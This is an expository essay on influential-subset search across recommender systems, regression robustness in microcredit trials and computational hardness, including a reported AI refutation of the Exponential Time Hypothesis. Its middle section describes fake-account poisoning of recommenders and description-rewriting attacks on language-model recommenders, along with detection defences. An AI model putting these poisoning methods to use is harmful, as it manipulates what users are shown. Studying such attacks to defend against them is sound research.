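Additive estimates can still be useful. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared them with retraining for many kinds of groups on real datasets. The predicted and actual effects correlated well, even where the estimates were far off in size. This is encouraging for ranking, which needs only the right order. But Koh and colleagues also showed that the correlation need not hold in general. Even a method that orders most groups correctly can miss the most influential one, because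 that group is an extreme case.

Tran and colleagues tested summed scores on recommenders. For each of 452 MovieLens users, they found a small set of ratings whose removal should change the top recommendation, deleted those ratings and retrained the model.

- In a recommender that uses relations between films, the predicted replacement took over in about 82 per cent of cases. The sets averaged fewer than three ratings.
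- In neural collaborative filtering, which replaces the multiplication of lists with a neural network, it took over in only about 57 per cent. The sets averaged between four and five ratings. The typical error in the estimated effect, 0.36, was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the true effects, 0.34.

Tran and colleagues attribute some of the errors to the method overestimating a set's effect and so stopping before it had removed enough ratings. They attribute others to a shortcut that ignores most of the network's parameters, so not all the errors come from adding up scores. Their sets were also tiny compared with 400 users, and they note that the summed scores become less accurate as the set grows.

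### A recommender problem that really is NP-hard

In *RecMax*, Goyal and Lakshmanan (2012) proved a hardness result for choosing users in a recommender system. In their problem, a company gives a new product to k users, who rate it highly, and wants the system to recommend it to as many other people as possible. The simplest recommender they consider predicts a person's rating as a weighted average of the most similar users' ratings.

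The proof starts from a network of friends. A person is encircled if all their friends are among the k chosen people, and the problem is to choose k people who encircle as many others as possible. Two encircled people can't be friends, since both would then have to be chosen. Encircling many people therefore means finding a large group with no friendships inside it, which is the clique problem with friends and non-friends swapped.

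Goyal and Lakshmanan turn such a network into a set of ratings. Two friends become two users who have rated the same item, which makes them similar. They add users with opposite tastes, who rate the new product poorly and lower everyone's predicted rating. They set the recommendation threshold so that the system recommends the product to a person if and only if all their friends have rated it.

In the earlier example, the only friendships among the five people are 1–2, 2–3 and 4–5. If 2 and 4 rate the product, the system recommends it to the other three. If 1 and 3 rate it, only 2 gets the recommendation.

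Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem can guarantee a result within a factor of N^(1−ε) of the best, where N is the number of users and ε is any number above 0. Kempe and colleagues found the same limit for networks in which people join only after several friends have. The cause is similar here, because one more rating may have no effect until enough similar users have rated the product.

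The hardness result concerns the worst case, and a simple rule did well on real ratings. In a sample of 10,000 Yahoo! Music users, 500 randomly chosen seeds led to 3,719 recommendations. The 500 users who gave the highest average ratings led to 5,073, while the 500 who had rated the most artists led to only 132.

Goyal and Lakshmanan thought it very likely that the problem stays hard under matrix factorisation, but they proved this only for recommenders based on similar users or similar items. Their problem also differs from the one Fang and colleagues pose, because it involves adding ratings to the system instead of removing users.

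### What the selection gained the attacker

Fang and colleagues judged the selected users by how well the attack worked. They compared three groups of real users: the 400 with the highest scores, 400 picked at random, and everyone. For each group, they chose the fake accounts' ratings to get the target into that group's top-ten lists. They then measured the hit ratio, which is the share of all real users whose top ten included the target. Without an attack, this ratio was below 0.2 per cent on both datasets.

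The table gives hit ratios in per cent, averaged over ten randomly chosen target items. The first column is the number of fake users as a share of real users.

| Fake users | Music: random 400 | Music: everyone | Music: selected 400 | Yelp: random 400 | Yelp: everyone | Yelp: selected 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.5% | 9.4 | 13.6 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 23.0 | 22.6 |
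| 1% | 20.5 | 24.9 | 25.7 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 44.2 |
| 3% | 35.1 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 49.2 | 53.2 | 54.3 |
| 5% | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.2 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 68.1 |

The 400 selected users beat the 400 random users in all ten comparisons, so the scores carry useful information. Their advantage over using all users is much smaller, at most 1.9 percentage points. On Yelp, using all users did slightly better with 0.5 per cent fake users, and the two were almost equal with 5 per cent. Fang and colleagues give no error ranges, and with only ten target items, some of these gaps may be due to chance.

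Most of the improvement over earlier attacks came without selecting influential users. On Yelp with 0.5 per cent fake users, two older methods reached 16.2 and 17.6 per cent, while targeting all users' top-ten lists directly reached 23.0 per cent.

The attacker may not need to choose a subset. Fang and colleagues also tested keeping all the real users and weighting each one by π(u). This did better than selecting 400 users in nine of the ten cases but took more computing time, so limiting the group to 400 mainly saves computation.

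The hit ratio in these experiments measures how many people see the target after an attack aimed at the selected users. None of the experiments measured the set effect. Fang and colleagues didn't remove the 400 selected users, retrain the recommender and compare the change in predictions with the change from removing another 400. A group could be useful for an attack without being the one whose removal changes predictions most, so the higher hit ratios don't show that the ranking comes close to maximising E.

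### Finding the fake users

Fang and colleagues also tested a recommender that tries to remove fake accounts. For each attack, they trained a classifier on 800 fake and 800 real users, using six features of their ratings, and deleted everyone it flagged. On Yelp with 1 per cent fake users, this cut the hit ratio of the attack with selected users from 44.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across both datasets, the reduction ranged from about a quarter to almost four-fifths and was smallest with 3 per cent fake users. The classifier missed a large share of the fake accounts, even though it had been trained on examples of the same attack, which a real company might not have.

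Selection again made only a small difference. Using the 400 selected users worked better than using all users in nine of ten cases. The exception was Music with 1 per cent fake users, where the hit ratio was 12.8 per cent with all users and 12.2 per cent with the selected users.

Research since then has moved beyond this setting, though fake users remain a problem. *Spattack* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for assuming access to all or most of the rating data, which outsiders rarely have, although Fang and colleagues did find that their attack still worked, less strongly, when the attacker saw only some of the ratings. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) tested three defences on MovieLens, and against one existing attack they reduced the damage by only about 7 to 20 per cent. In recommenders built on language models, an attacker can rewrite an item's description instead of creating accounts.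 *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that this requires few resources and no access to the model's internals, and that existing defences against poisoned data have limited effect. *AlignPoison* (2026) develops targeted poisoning for recommenders that generate their suggestions. Defenders use language models too. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes P-Scanner, a detector trained on a varied set of poisoned item titles to look for suspicious ones, and *GuardAgent* (2026) proposes an agent with a memory that adapts as it looks for adversarial promotions.

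## Dropping a few households from a microcredit trial

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) shows that removing 15 of 16,561 households from a microcredit trial in Mexico reverses its result. The trial, which Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman published in 2015, gave randomly chosen communities greater access to small loans. Households offered the loans made on average $4.55 less business profit per fortnight than the others, adjusted for local prices, but the difference was not statistically significant (standard error 5.88).

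Dropping one particular household changes the estimate to +0.40. Dropping 15 changes it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a significant benefit, while dropping a different 14 changes it to −10.96, a significant harm. Giordano, Meager and Broderick (2022), in a talk also titled *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, said the policy implication of the original result was to disinvest in microcredit.

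Broderick and colleagues repeated the analysis for six other microcredit trials. None of the seven had found a significant effect on profit. The last two columns show how many households they dropped to change the sign of the estimate and to reach a significant result of the opposite sign.

| Trial | Estimate (standard error) | Sign change | Significant reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 (1.17%) | 40 (3.35%) |
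| Ethiopia | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 (0.03%) | 66 (2.12%) |
| India | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 (0.09%) | 32 (0.47%) |
| Mexico | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Mongolia | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 (1.66%) | 38 (3.95%) |
| Morocco | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 (0.20%) | 30 (0.55%) |
| Philippines | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 (0.81%) | 58 (5.21%) |

The largest trial, Mexico, was the easiest to overturn.

### Adding up the scores

Broderick and colleagues couldn't try every set of households. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) estimate that testing every possible set of 16 households out of 16,500 would take more than 10⁴⁶ years at one second per regression.

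Broderick and colleagues use one-pass ranking instead:

1. Fit the regression once on all the data.
2. Compute each household's influence score with the influence function, as in the recommender example.
3. Sort the scores and take the k that push the result furthest in the chosen direction.
4. Remove those households and run the regression again.

To look for a significant reversal, they apply the same steps to one end of the confidence interval instead of to the estimate itself.

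Step 3 assumes that the effect of removing a set is the sum of its members' scores. Step 4 checks the answer by rerunning the regression without the 15 households, so the +7.03 holds however rough the scores are. But the method could have missed a smaller set that also overturns the result, so 15 is only an upper limit on the number needed. For the same reason, a set that overturns a result may exist even when the method finds none.

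### Residual and leverage

Linear regression helps show when summed scores fail, because the set effect (the change after removing a set and refitting) has an exact formula. The simplest case is a line through the origin with slope β = Σxy / Σx². A point's residual, r = y − βx, is its vertical distance from the line. Its leverage, h = x² / Σx², is how far the line moves at that point if the point moves up by one unit. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is highest for the points farthest from x = 0.

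The influence score for removing a point is xr / Σx². For the exact effect of removing a whole set S, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give the formula

fall in slope = (Σ xr over the points in S) / (Σ x² over the points not in S).

The numerator is additive, but the denominator shrinks as S grows. When S is a single point with leverage h, the denominator is (1 − h) times the full Σx², so the true effect is the influence score divided by 1 − h. The score is almost right when h is small, but it is only a tenth of the true effect when h = 0.9.

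Now suppose the data contain c identical copies of a point. The formula gives a fall of c × score / (1 − ch) for removing all of them. Dividing this by the effect of removing one copy gives

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch).

With two copies and h = 0.4, the ratio is 2 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 6. Removing one copy changes little because the other keeps the line close to where it was, as Ivy's and Jon's ratings did in the recommender example. As h approaches 1/c, the ratio grows without limit. Hu and colleagues call this amplification and prove that the same ratio holds for regressions with any number of variables.

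Amplification can cause every method that starts from single points to fail. Suppose we want to lower the slope as much as possible by removing two of four points. A and B both lie at (2, 5.5), C at (1, 7) and D at (1, −9). Then Σxy is 20 and Σx² is 10, so the slope is 2. A and B each have a leverage of 0.4, and C and D each have 0.1.

| Removed | Summed influence scores | Summed single effects | Actual fall | New slope |
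|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.44 |
| A and C | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

Ranking by influence score, with or without correcting each score for leverage, selects C and then A or B. Adaptive greedy selection, which removes C first and can't put it back, selects the same pair. All three methods end with a slope of 0.40, although removing A and B would have made it negative.

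Leverage was tiny in the Mexican trial. In a comparison of two group averages, a household's leverage is 1 divided by the size of its group, or roughly 1/8,000 if the two groups were about equal. Adding up the scores of the 15 households would then misjudge the change in the estimate by only about 0.2 per cent, even if all 15 came from the same group. For the household whose removal changes the sign, the score predicted a change of 4.95, and rerunning the regression without it gave the same figure to two decimal places.

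### When two effects cancel

Removing two points can also do less than removing just one of them. This requires a model with at least two fitted numbers, such as a line with a slope and an intercept. Suppose five points lie at L = (−2, 10), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and R = (2, −60), and the aim is to raise the line's prediction at x = 0.

| Removed | Prediction at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 |
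| L | −6 |
| R | 1 |
| L and R | 0 |
| R and the point at x = −1 | 2.1 |
| L and the point at x = −1 | 10 |

R and L have the two largest single effects, so ranking removes both and reaches 0. Removing R alone would have reached 1. With R in the data, the line slopes steeply down and passes above L, so L pulls it down. Without R, the line is much flatter and passes below L, so L pulls it up. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation.

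Adaptive greedy selection does better. After removing R, it refits the line, finds that removing L would lower the prediction, and removes the point at x = −1 instead. Removing the two leftmost points would raise the prediction further, to 10, because their effects amplify each other.

### What Hu and colleagues proved

Hu and colleagues turned examples of this kind into theorems about linear regression. In their set-up, every training point follows an exact linear rule except two, whose errors have a ratio p. The output to change is a prediction for a particular mixture of those two points. They prove the following:

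- If one of the two points has higher leverage than the other, then for some p, ranking by influence score fails to find even the single most influential point.
- If each of the two points comes in c identical copies, again with unequal leverage, then for some p, ranking by exact single effects fails to find the best set of c points. The cause is amplification.
- If moving one of the two points changes the line's height at the other, then for some p, ranking by exact single effects fails to find the best pair. The cause is cancellation.

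Ranking by exact single effects works when no point affects the line's height at any other point. In practice almost every pair of points interacts a little, so Hu and colleagues call the method fragile. But their theorems show only that a bad p exists for each arrangement of points, not how often real errors come close to it.

They prove that adaptive greedy selection finds the best pair when the two points cancel, provided the most influential single point belongs to that pair. This condition fails in the five-point example, where the best pair leaves out R. They also prove that the method can fail in the same way as ranking when there are clusters of identical points, because it may start in the wrong cluster and can't undo the choice.

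Their guarantee covers only a budget of two. With larger budgets, they write, it isn't even clear how to define cancellation.

### Concrete, waveforms and digits

Hu and colleagues also compared ranking with adaptive selection on real and simulated data, using 50 test cases for each task. For each test case, they tried to find the training points whose removal would most change the model's output for that case.

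The first task was to predict the strength of concrete from eight measurements, using linear regression on 1,030 samples. The second was to distinguish two kinds of simulated waveform by logistic regression, and the third was to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with a small neural network trained on 5,000 images. On all three tasks, adaptive selection produced a larger average change than ranking at every budget tested. It also did better than ranking on more of the individual test cases.

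A further test used artificial data with two opposing clusters of 50 points among 1,000. The two methods did about equally well when removing fewer than 50 points. Above 50, adaptive selection did clearly better, because by then it had removed one whole cluster and could measure the influence of the remaining points without it.

Both regressions took no more than two minutes, but the digit experiment took about 28 hours. Training a neural network doesn't lead to a single best solution, so Hu and colleagues trained five networks each time and averaged their outputs. To speed this up, they removed images in groups of five and restarted training from the previous networks. Adaptive selection still performed better when they repeated the experiment with other random seeds, though by varying margins.

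These comparisons show which method does better, but not how close either comes to the best possible set, which nobody could compute for these tasks.

### Why the usual guarantee doesn't apply

The 63 per cent guarantee needs a set effect that is monotone and submodular, and cancellation means it isn't monotone. Hu and colleagues' doubts about submodularity rest on the second-order estimate, which adds a term for each pair of points to the individual scores. This estimate is submodular only if no two points reinforce each other. Hu and colleagues show that if the residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that no two points do so is at most (1/2)^(n/2) for n training points. With 100 training points, that is less than one in a quadrillion.

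Their argument concerns an approximation, but the formula for identical points shows that the set effect itself isn't submodular in many regressions. If a point has an identical copy, removing the second of the two changes the output 1/(1 − 2h) times as much as removing the first, or five times as much when h = 0.4. These increasing returns violate submodularity whenever the data contain such a pair and removing it moves the output in the desired direction.

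The lack of submodularity doesn't show that approximate solutions are hard to find, though Hu and colleagues expect them to be. Another method may still work, and Konrad and Kuschnig have a fast algorithm that finds the best set exactly for regressions with a single variable.

### Seven methods, six datasets

Huang and colleagues asked a more practical question. If dropping less than 1 per cent of the data can change the sign of a regression coefficient, will a given method find a set that does it? They tested seven methods:

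- ranking by influence score, as Broderick and colleagues do;
- ranking by exact single effects;
- adaptive greedy selection with influence scores;
- adaptive greedy selection with exact single effects;
- NetApprox, a method based on linear programming;
- FH-Gurobi, which passes the problem to a commercial optimisation program;
- FH-Gurobi with a warm start, which first solves an easier version where points can be partly removed.

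They made three of the datasets themselves, each with 1,000 ordinary points. The first adds a single point a million units away. The second adds a distant group of ten points, so the overall trend rises although it falls within each group. The third also adds a distant group of ten, but its ordinary points have almost no horizontal spread, so they barely determine a slope on their own.

The other three came from real research: the activity of two genes in 65,539 mouse cells, house prices and swimming-pool sizes in Ames, Iowa, and the body measurements of sparrows. Dropping 172 cells, three houses or one sparrow is enough to change the sign.

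The table shows whether the coefficient changed sign after removing the points each method chose.

| Method | One outlier | Opposing trends | Narrow spread | Genes | Houses | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, influence scores | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ranking, exact effects | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Adaptive, influence scores | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
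| Adaptive, exact effects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NetApprox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FH-Gurobi | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| FH-Gurobi, warm start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only adaptive selection with exact single effects passed every test.

Influence scores miss the single outlier because its leverage, h, is almost 1. It pulls the fitted line so close to itself that its residual, and therefore its score, is nearly zero. Dividing the score by 1 − h corrects this. With ten outliers that correction isn't enough, because the other nine hold the line in place when one is removed. Adaptive selection removes them one at a time, and each removal makes the rest easier to detect.

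The warm-start failure on the gene data was a near miss: removing its 172 cells left a slope of 0.0015, down from 0.536.

Adaptive selection was also faster than the optimisation methods. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 variables, adaptive selection with exact effects took 76 seconds and NetApprox took almost an hour. FH-Gurobi with a warm start needed more than an hour with only ten variables. Ranking by influence score took 0.03 seconds, so it may remain the only practical choice for very large problems.

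These results don't show how often the methods fail in general, because Huang and colleagues were looking for data on which they do. They also report real datasets on which all seven succeed. They thinned the house and sparrow data so that the decisive points made up nearly 1 per cent. On real data, they knew a decisive set existed only if at least one method found it. If every method missed the set, the dataset would have looked robust and no failure would have been counted.

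They recommend selecting points adaptively, using exact effects, and plotting the data. In their examples, the troublesome points had extreme leverage and would be immediately visible in a scatter plot.

### Can both findings be right?

Hu and colleagues prove that adaptive selection can fail, but Huang and colleagues could not find realistic data on which its exact version fails. Hu and colleagues count a method as failing if it misses the best set of a given size, whereas Huang and colleagues count it as failing only if some set of at most 1 per cent of the data would change the conclusion and the method finds none. Huang and colleagues reason that an analyst who would worry if two points in 10,000 could change the conclusion would also worry if it took three.

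The four-point example shows the difference. With a budget of two, adaptive selection leaves the slope at 0.40, while removing the best pair would have made it −1. With a budget of three, it also removes the other copy and the slope turns negative, so it needs one more point than necessary to change the sign. In a dataset of thousands, one extra point would rarely change an analyst's verdict.

The known counterexamples also tend to involve removing a large share of the data or rely on a special arrangement of it. Konrad and Kuschnig illustrate greedy failure with five points, three of which must be removed. Huang and colleagues describe adversarial datasets on which adaptive selection fails, building on a construction by Moitra and Rohatgi. They found no natural example in the six datasets they tested, which is encouraging for ordinary regressions but doesn't establish that none exists. They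 also tested only changes of sign, not changes of significance.

### Warning or ordinary noise?

When dropping a small set of data points overturns a result, Broderick and colleagues take it as a warning that the result may not generalise. Surveys miss some people, and not at random, and the population a policy will affect differs from the one in the study. A conclusion that depends on 15 households may not hold in a slightly different population. The researchers recommend treating such results as less widely applicable rather than discarding them.

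Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, object that a change of sign or significance is an ad hoc standard that can flag stable results and miss real problems. The most influential set is the extreme case among an enormous number of sets, so its effect will be large even in ordinary random data. Konrad and Kuschnig think researchers should instead check whether the largest effect exceeds what natural sampling variation would produce, and they have developed a significance test for this.

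Broderick and colleagues' own theory gives this objection some support. They show that the largest change from dropping a fixed share of the data is approximately the noise multiplied by a factor that reflects the shape of the distribution. The noise is the standard error times √N, where N is the sample size. Collecting more data shrinks the standard error but not the noise, so it doesn't remove this kind of fragility, even if the model is correct and there are no outliers.

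When the influence scores follow a normal distribution, the shape factor for dropping 1 per cent is 0.0266, so the largest change is 0.0266 × √N standard errors. This exceeds 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, once N is above about 5,400. In any larger sample of this kind, an analyst can turn a non-significant result into a significant one by dropping 1 per cent of the data. Broderick and colleagues state more generally that non-significance is always fragile in a large enough sample. So we learn little from the mere fact that someone can overturn a null result in a trial of 16,561 households.

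Statistically significant results can be fragile too. In a study of Medicaid, American public health insurance for people on low incomes, most of the seven estimated health benefits had p-values well below 0.01. Yet all seven changed sign when Broderick and colleagues dropped between 0.3 and 1.2 per cent of the sample. With about 23,000 people and normally distributed influence scores, dropping the most influential 1 per cent would be expected to move an estimate by about four standard errors, so even these sign changes are not evidence of unusual data.

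Not every result is fragile. Reversing the final estimate of a Mexican cash-transfer programme's effect on poor households required dropping 6.6 per cent of the sample. But the estimated effect on their better-off neighbours lost statistical significance after three data points were dropped, although the original researchers had already excluded the highest spenders.

The microcredit result is more extreme than this kind of noise would explain. If the scores were normally distributed, dropping the 15 most influential of the 16,561 households would move the estimate by about 0.4 standard errors, but in the Mexican trial it moved by about 2. The one household whose removal changes the estimate's sign accounts for around 70 per cent of the squared standard error. If the two groups were about equal in size, that household's reported profit or loss must have differed from its group's average by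 about 40,000 dollars a fortnight.

Whether that makes its influence excessive depends on how we expect profits to be distributed. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that a few points can have enormous influence through sampling variation alone when data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, as they are in household profits. If the 40,000 dollars is a recording error, the estimate without that household is better. If it is real, a few very large gains and losses may be part of what happens to borrowers, and dropping them would remove some of what the trial set out to measure.

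## Regression: what is hard and what can be solved exactly

How hard it is to find the most influential set in a regression depends mostly on the number of coefficients. With a single coefficient, a fast algorithm can find the set exactly. If the number of coefficients can grow with the data, the problem is NP-hard, and even a rough answer can be too hard to compute.

The hardness comes from a related problem called robust regression, where some rows may be wrong. The task is to ignore at most k rows so that a linear model fits the rest as well as possible. Price, Silwal and Zhou (2022) proved in *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* that this problem is NP-hard, even to approximate.

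In the proof, each row is an equation such as x₁ + x₂ − x₃ = 5, and the unknowns are the model's coefficients. The model fits a group of rows perfectly if one choice of unknowns solves all their equations. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some choice of unknowns solves 99 per cent of the equations from systems where no choice solves more than 10 per cent.

Ignoring 1 per cent of the rows brings the error to zero in a system of the first kind, but in the second kind the error stays above zero even after ignoring 90 per cent. Suppose a fast algorithm could always get within a factor of a thousand of the smallest possible error. It could be used to distinguish the two kinds, because it would have to reach zero on the first, where a thousand times the smallest error is still zero, and could never reach zero on the second. The same argument works if the algorithm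 may ignore 90 times as many rows as the budget allows.

### From a perfect fit to a change of sign

A short reduction connects robust regression, which minimises the error that remains, with the problem of finding the most influential set, which maximises the change in some output. The reduction turns any system of equations into a regression in which a coefficient changes sign exactly when the remaining equations have a solution.

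Equation i has the form a_i · x = b_i, where a_i lists the numbers that multiply the unknowns. Each equation becomes one data point, with b_i as both its outcome and its "treatment", and a_i as its other variables. One extra point has treatment ε, outcome −ε and zeros elsewhere, where ε is a very small number.

Let β be the coefficient on the treatment. For the ordinary points, the treatment already explains β · b_i, which leaves (1 − β) · b_i for the other variables to explain. If D is the smallest squared error with which any x fits the remaining equations, these points contribute (1 − β)² D. The extra point contributes ε² (1 + β)². The regression minimises the sum of the two, which gives

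β = (D − ε²) / (D + ε²).

If the remaining equations have a solution, D is 0 and β is −1. Otherwise D is positive, and so is β, provided that ε² is smaller than D. When the equations contain only whole numbers, D can't be positive and arbitrarily small, so one can choose an ε that works for every possible set of dropped points. (Dropping the extra point doesn't help, because it removes the only thing that pulls β below zero.)

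For example, take the three equations x = 2, x = 2 and x = 5, with ε = 0.1. The best fit is x = 3, with errors of 1, 1 and 2, so D is 6 and β is 0.997. Dropping the third equation leaves two that agree, and β falls to −1. Dropping the first instead lowers D to 4.5 and β to 0.996.

Finding the fewest points whose removal changes a coefficient's sign is therefore NP-hard too. The gap in Price and colleagues' result also carries over. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish a regression where dropping 1 per cent of the points can change the sign from one where even dropping almost 90 per cent cannot.

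The hard regressions are very different from a microcredit trial. Their number of variables is very large and grows with the number of points, and they have an almost perfect fit hidden among contradictory rows. A trial has thousands of households and often only one variable of interest.

### Few variables, many points

In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) studied how few points must be removed from a regression to bring a chosen coefficient to zero, when there are many points, n, and few variables, d. They allowed a point to be partly removed by lowering its weight. Their exact algorithm takes n^O(d³) steps, which is polynomial for any fixed d but far from practical. Ignoring constants, 1,000 points and three variables would take 1,000²⁷ steps, or 10⁸¹.

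They also proved that no algorithm solves the problem exactly in n^o(d) time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The exponent of n therefore has to grow at least in proportion to d, the number of variables.

Moitra and Rohatgi's proof, like Price and colleagues', starts from the problem of satisfying as many linear equations as possible. We can use the clique problem to show why the number of variables matters. Suppose we want to know whether a network contains a clique of q people. We number the people and use q unknowns, x₁ to x_q, each meant to equal the number of one clique member.

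1. For each unknown x_i and each person v, write the equation x_i = v.
2. For each pair of unknowns x_i and x_j and each pair of friends u and v, write x_i + M x_j = u + M v, where M is larger than the number of people. Write it again with u and v swapped.

The equations for any one unknown have the same left side but different right sides, so at most one of them can hold. The same is true of the equations for any one pair of unknowns. At most q + q(q − 1)/2 equations can therefore hold at once, and that many hold only if every unknown stands for a person and every two of those people are friends.

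In the earlier network of five people, all are friends except the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 4–5. With q = 3 and M = 10, there are 57 equations. The clique of 1, 3 and 5 gives the values x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 5, which satisfy six equations, the most possible. One of the six is x₁ + 10x₂ = 31, which is included because 1 and 3 are friends, whereas x₁ + 10x₂ = 21 is left out because 1 and 2 are not.

The reduction from equations to a change of sign then gives a regression with q + 1 variables. An algorithm that solved such regressions in n^o(d) time could also find cliques of size q in n^o(q) time, which the Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out.

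### The hypothesis is false

Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 0. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

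AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI announced its result first, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* on 26 October, and Anthropic published its own proof the same day. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both models had found their algorithms on 16 October, and Anthropic's worked without human input. Both companies also published proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page refutation. Cook (2026) describes it as simpler than the original proofs in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

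The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent is no longer a fixed multiple of n, because log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring constants, the ratio is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables.

Moitra and Rohatgi argued that a fast enough regression algorithm would give a 3-SAT algorithm that the hypothesis ruled out. Such a 3-SAT algorithm now exists, so there is no contradiction, and their argument no longer supports the lower bound. Many other results are in the same position. Novaknown reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume the hypothesis or something stronger.

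None of this makes regression faster to solve. The reductions turn 3-SAT problems into regressions, so they don't turn a faster 3-SAT algorithm into a faster regression algorithm. Similarly, Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. He also points out that a false hypothesis can have true consequences. There may still be no n^o(d) algorithm for regression, but this hypothesis is no longer a reason to think so.

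The NP-hardness results need only P ≠ NP, so the refutation doesn't affect them.

### Rebuilding the lower bounds

Researchers have started to base old lower bounds on new assumptions. A 2017 paper by Pasin Manurangsi had "ETH-hardness" in its title. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites a new version, posted the day after the announcements, with "Almost-ETH-hardness" in the title instead.

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses a different assumption, which is about how running time depends on a budget or some other parameter. Vertex cover, the problem of choosing k people so that every friendship includes at least one of them, is an example of good dependence. An algorithm can take any friendship not yet covered, try choosing each of the two friends in turn, and repeat. After k choices there are at most 2^k possibilities, and the work for each is polynomial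 in the size of the network. Finding a clique by checking every group of k people in a network of n takes about n^k steps, which is far worse when n is large.

The assumption FPT ≠ W[1] means that no algorithm for clique runs in f(k) times a polynomial in n. Molter surveys which of the old bounds follow from this assumption and proves seven more, for problems about graphs and set systems. Regression isn't one of the seven, but the reduction above turns the search for a clique of size q into a regression problem with q + 1 variables. So if FPT ≠ W[1], no exact algorithm for finding the fewest points that change a sign can run in f(d) times a polynomial in n.

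This is weaker than Moitra and Rohatgi's result because it allows running times such as n^√d. With 1,000 points and ten variables, n^d is 10³⁰, while n^√d is about 3 × 10⁹.

Most analysts, though, need a rough answer more than an exact one. Moitra and Rohatgi noted that their bound applied only to exact algorithms, and that it hardly matters whether a conclusion depends on 1 or 2 per cent of the data. They found faster approximate algorithms for data in which no linear model fits more than a small share of the points almost perfectly. This condition excludes the systems of equations in the hardness proofs, where the difficulty is finding a large group of rows that fit perfectly.

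Robust regression also has a lower bound that depends on k, the number of ignored rows. Price and colleagues showed that the problem takes at least about n^(k/2) time, assuming that finding the lightest clique of k people in a weighted network takes about n^k time. They also gave an algorithm that nearly matches this bound when some k rows can be ignored to leave a perfect fit. It searches for two groups of k/2 rows that together explain the errors, instead of trying every group of k. I wouldn't put much weight on the lower bound, because its assumption is closely related to the k-Clique hypothesis, and another paper that *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* cites is titled "The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good".

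### One coefficient, one ratio

With a single coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig avoid all of this. They start from the formula given earlier for the exact fall in a line's slope after removing a set S. With a weight w = xr (position times residual) and a cost c = x² for each point, it becomes

fall in slope = W(S) / G(S),

where W(S) is the sum of w over the removed points and G(S) is the sum of c over the points that remain.

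A point can be worth removing because its w is large, or because its c is large, so that removing it shrinks G and magnifies the effect of the other points in the set.

Suppose there are five points and a budget of two. The costs add up to 12, so G is 12 minus the costs of the removed points.

| Point | w | c |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2.5 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 4 |
| E | −11.5 | 2 |

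Ranking by w picks A and B, whose removal lowers the slope by 7/10 = 0.70. Adaptive greedy selection also starts with A, because removing it alone lowers the slope by 4/11, more than any other point. It then adds C, for a total drop of 6.5/7 ≈ 0.93. The best pair is C and D, whose removal lowers the slope by 4.5/4 = 1.125. If the slope was initially 1, this is the only pair whose removal makes it negative.

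Konrad and Kuschnig find the best pair with a method that Dinkelbach published in 1967. Instead of maximising the ratio directly, it asks whether any set can beat a given value η. As G is positive, W(S)/G(S) is above η exactly when W(S) − ηG(S) is above zero. If T is the sum of all the costs, this difference equals

Σ (w + ηc) − ηT, summed over the points in S.

The last term is the same for every set, and the rest is a sum of one score, w + ηc, for each point in the set. The k points with the highest scores therefore maximise the expression. The method finds them by sorting, computes the ratio for that set and uses it as the next η.

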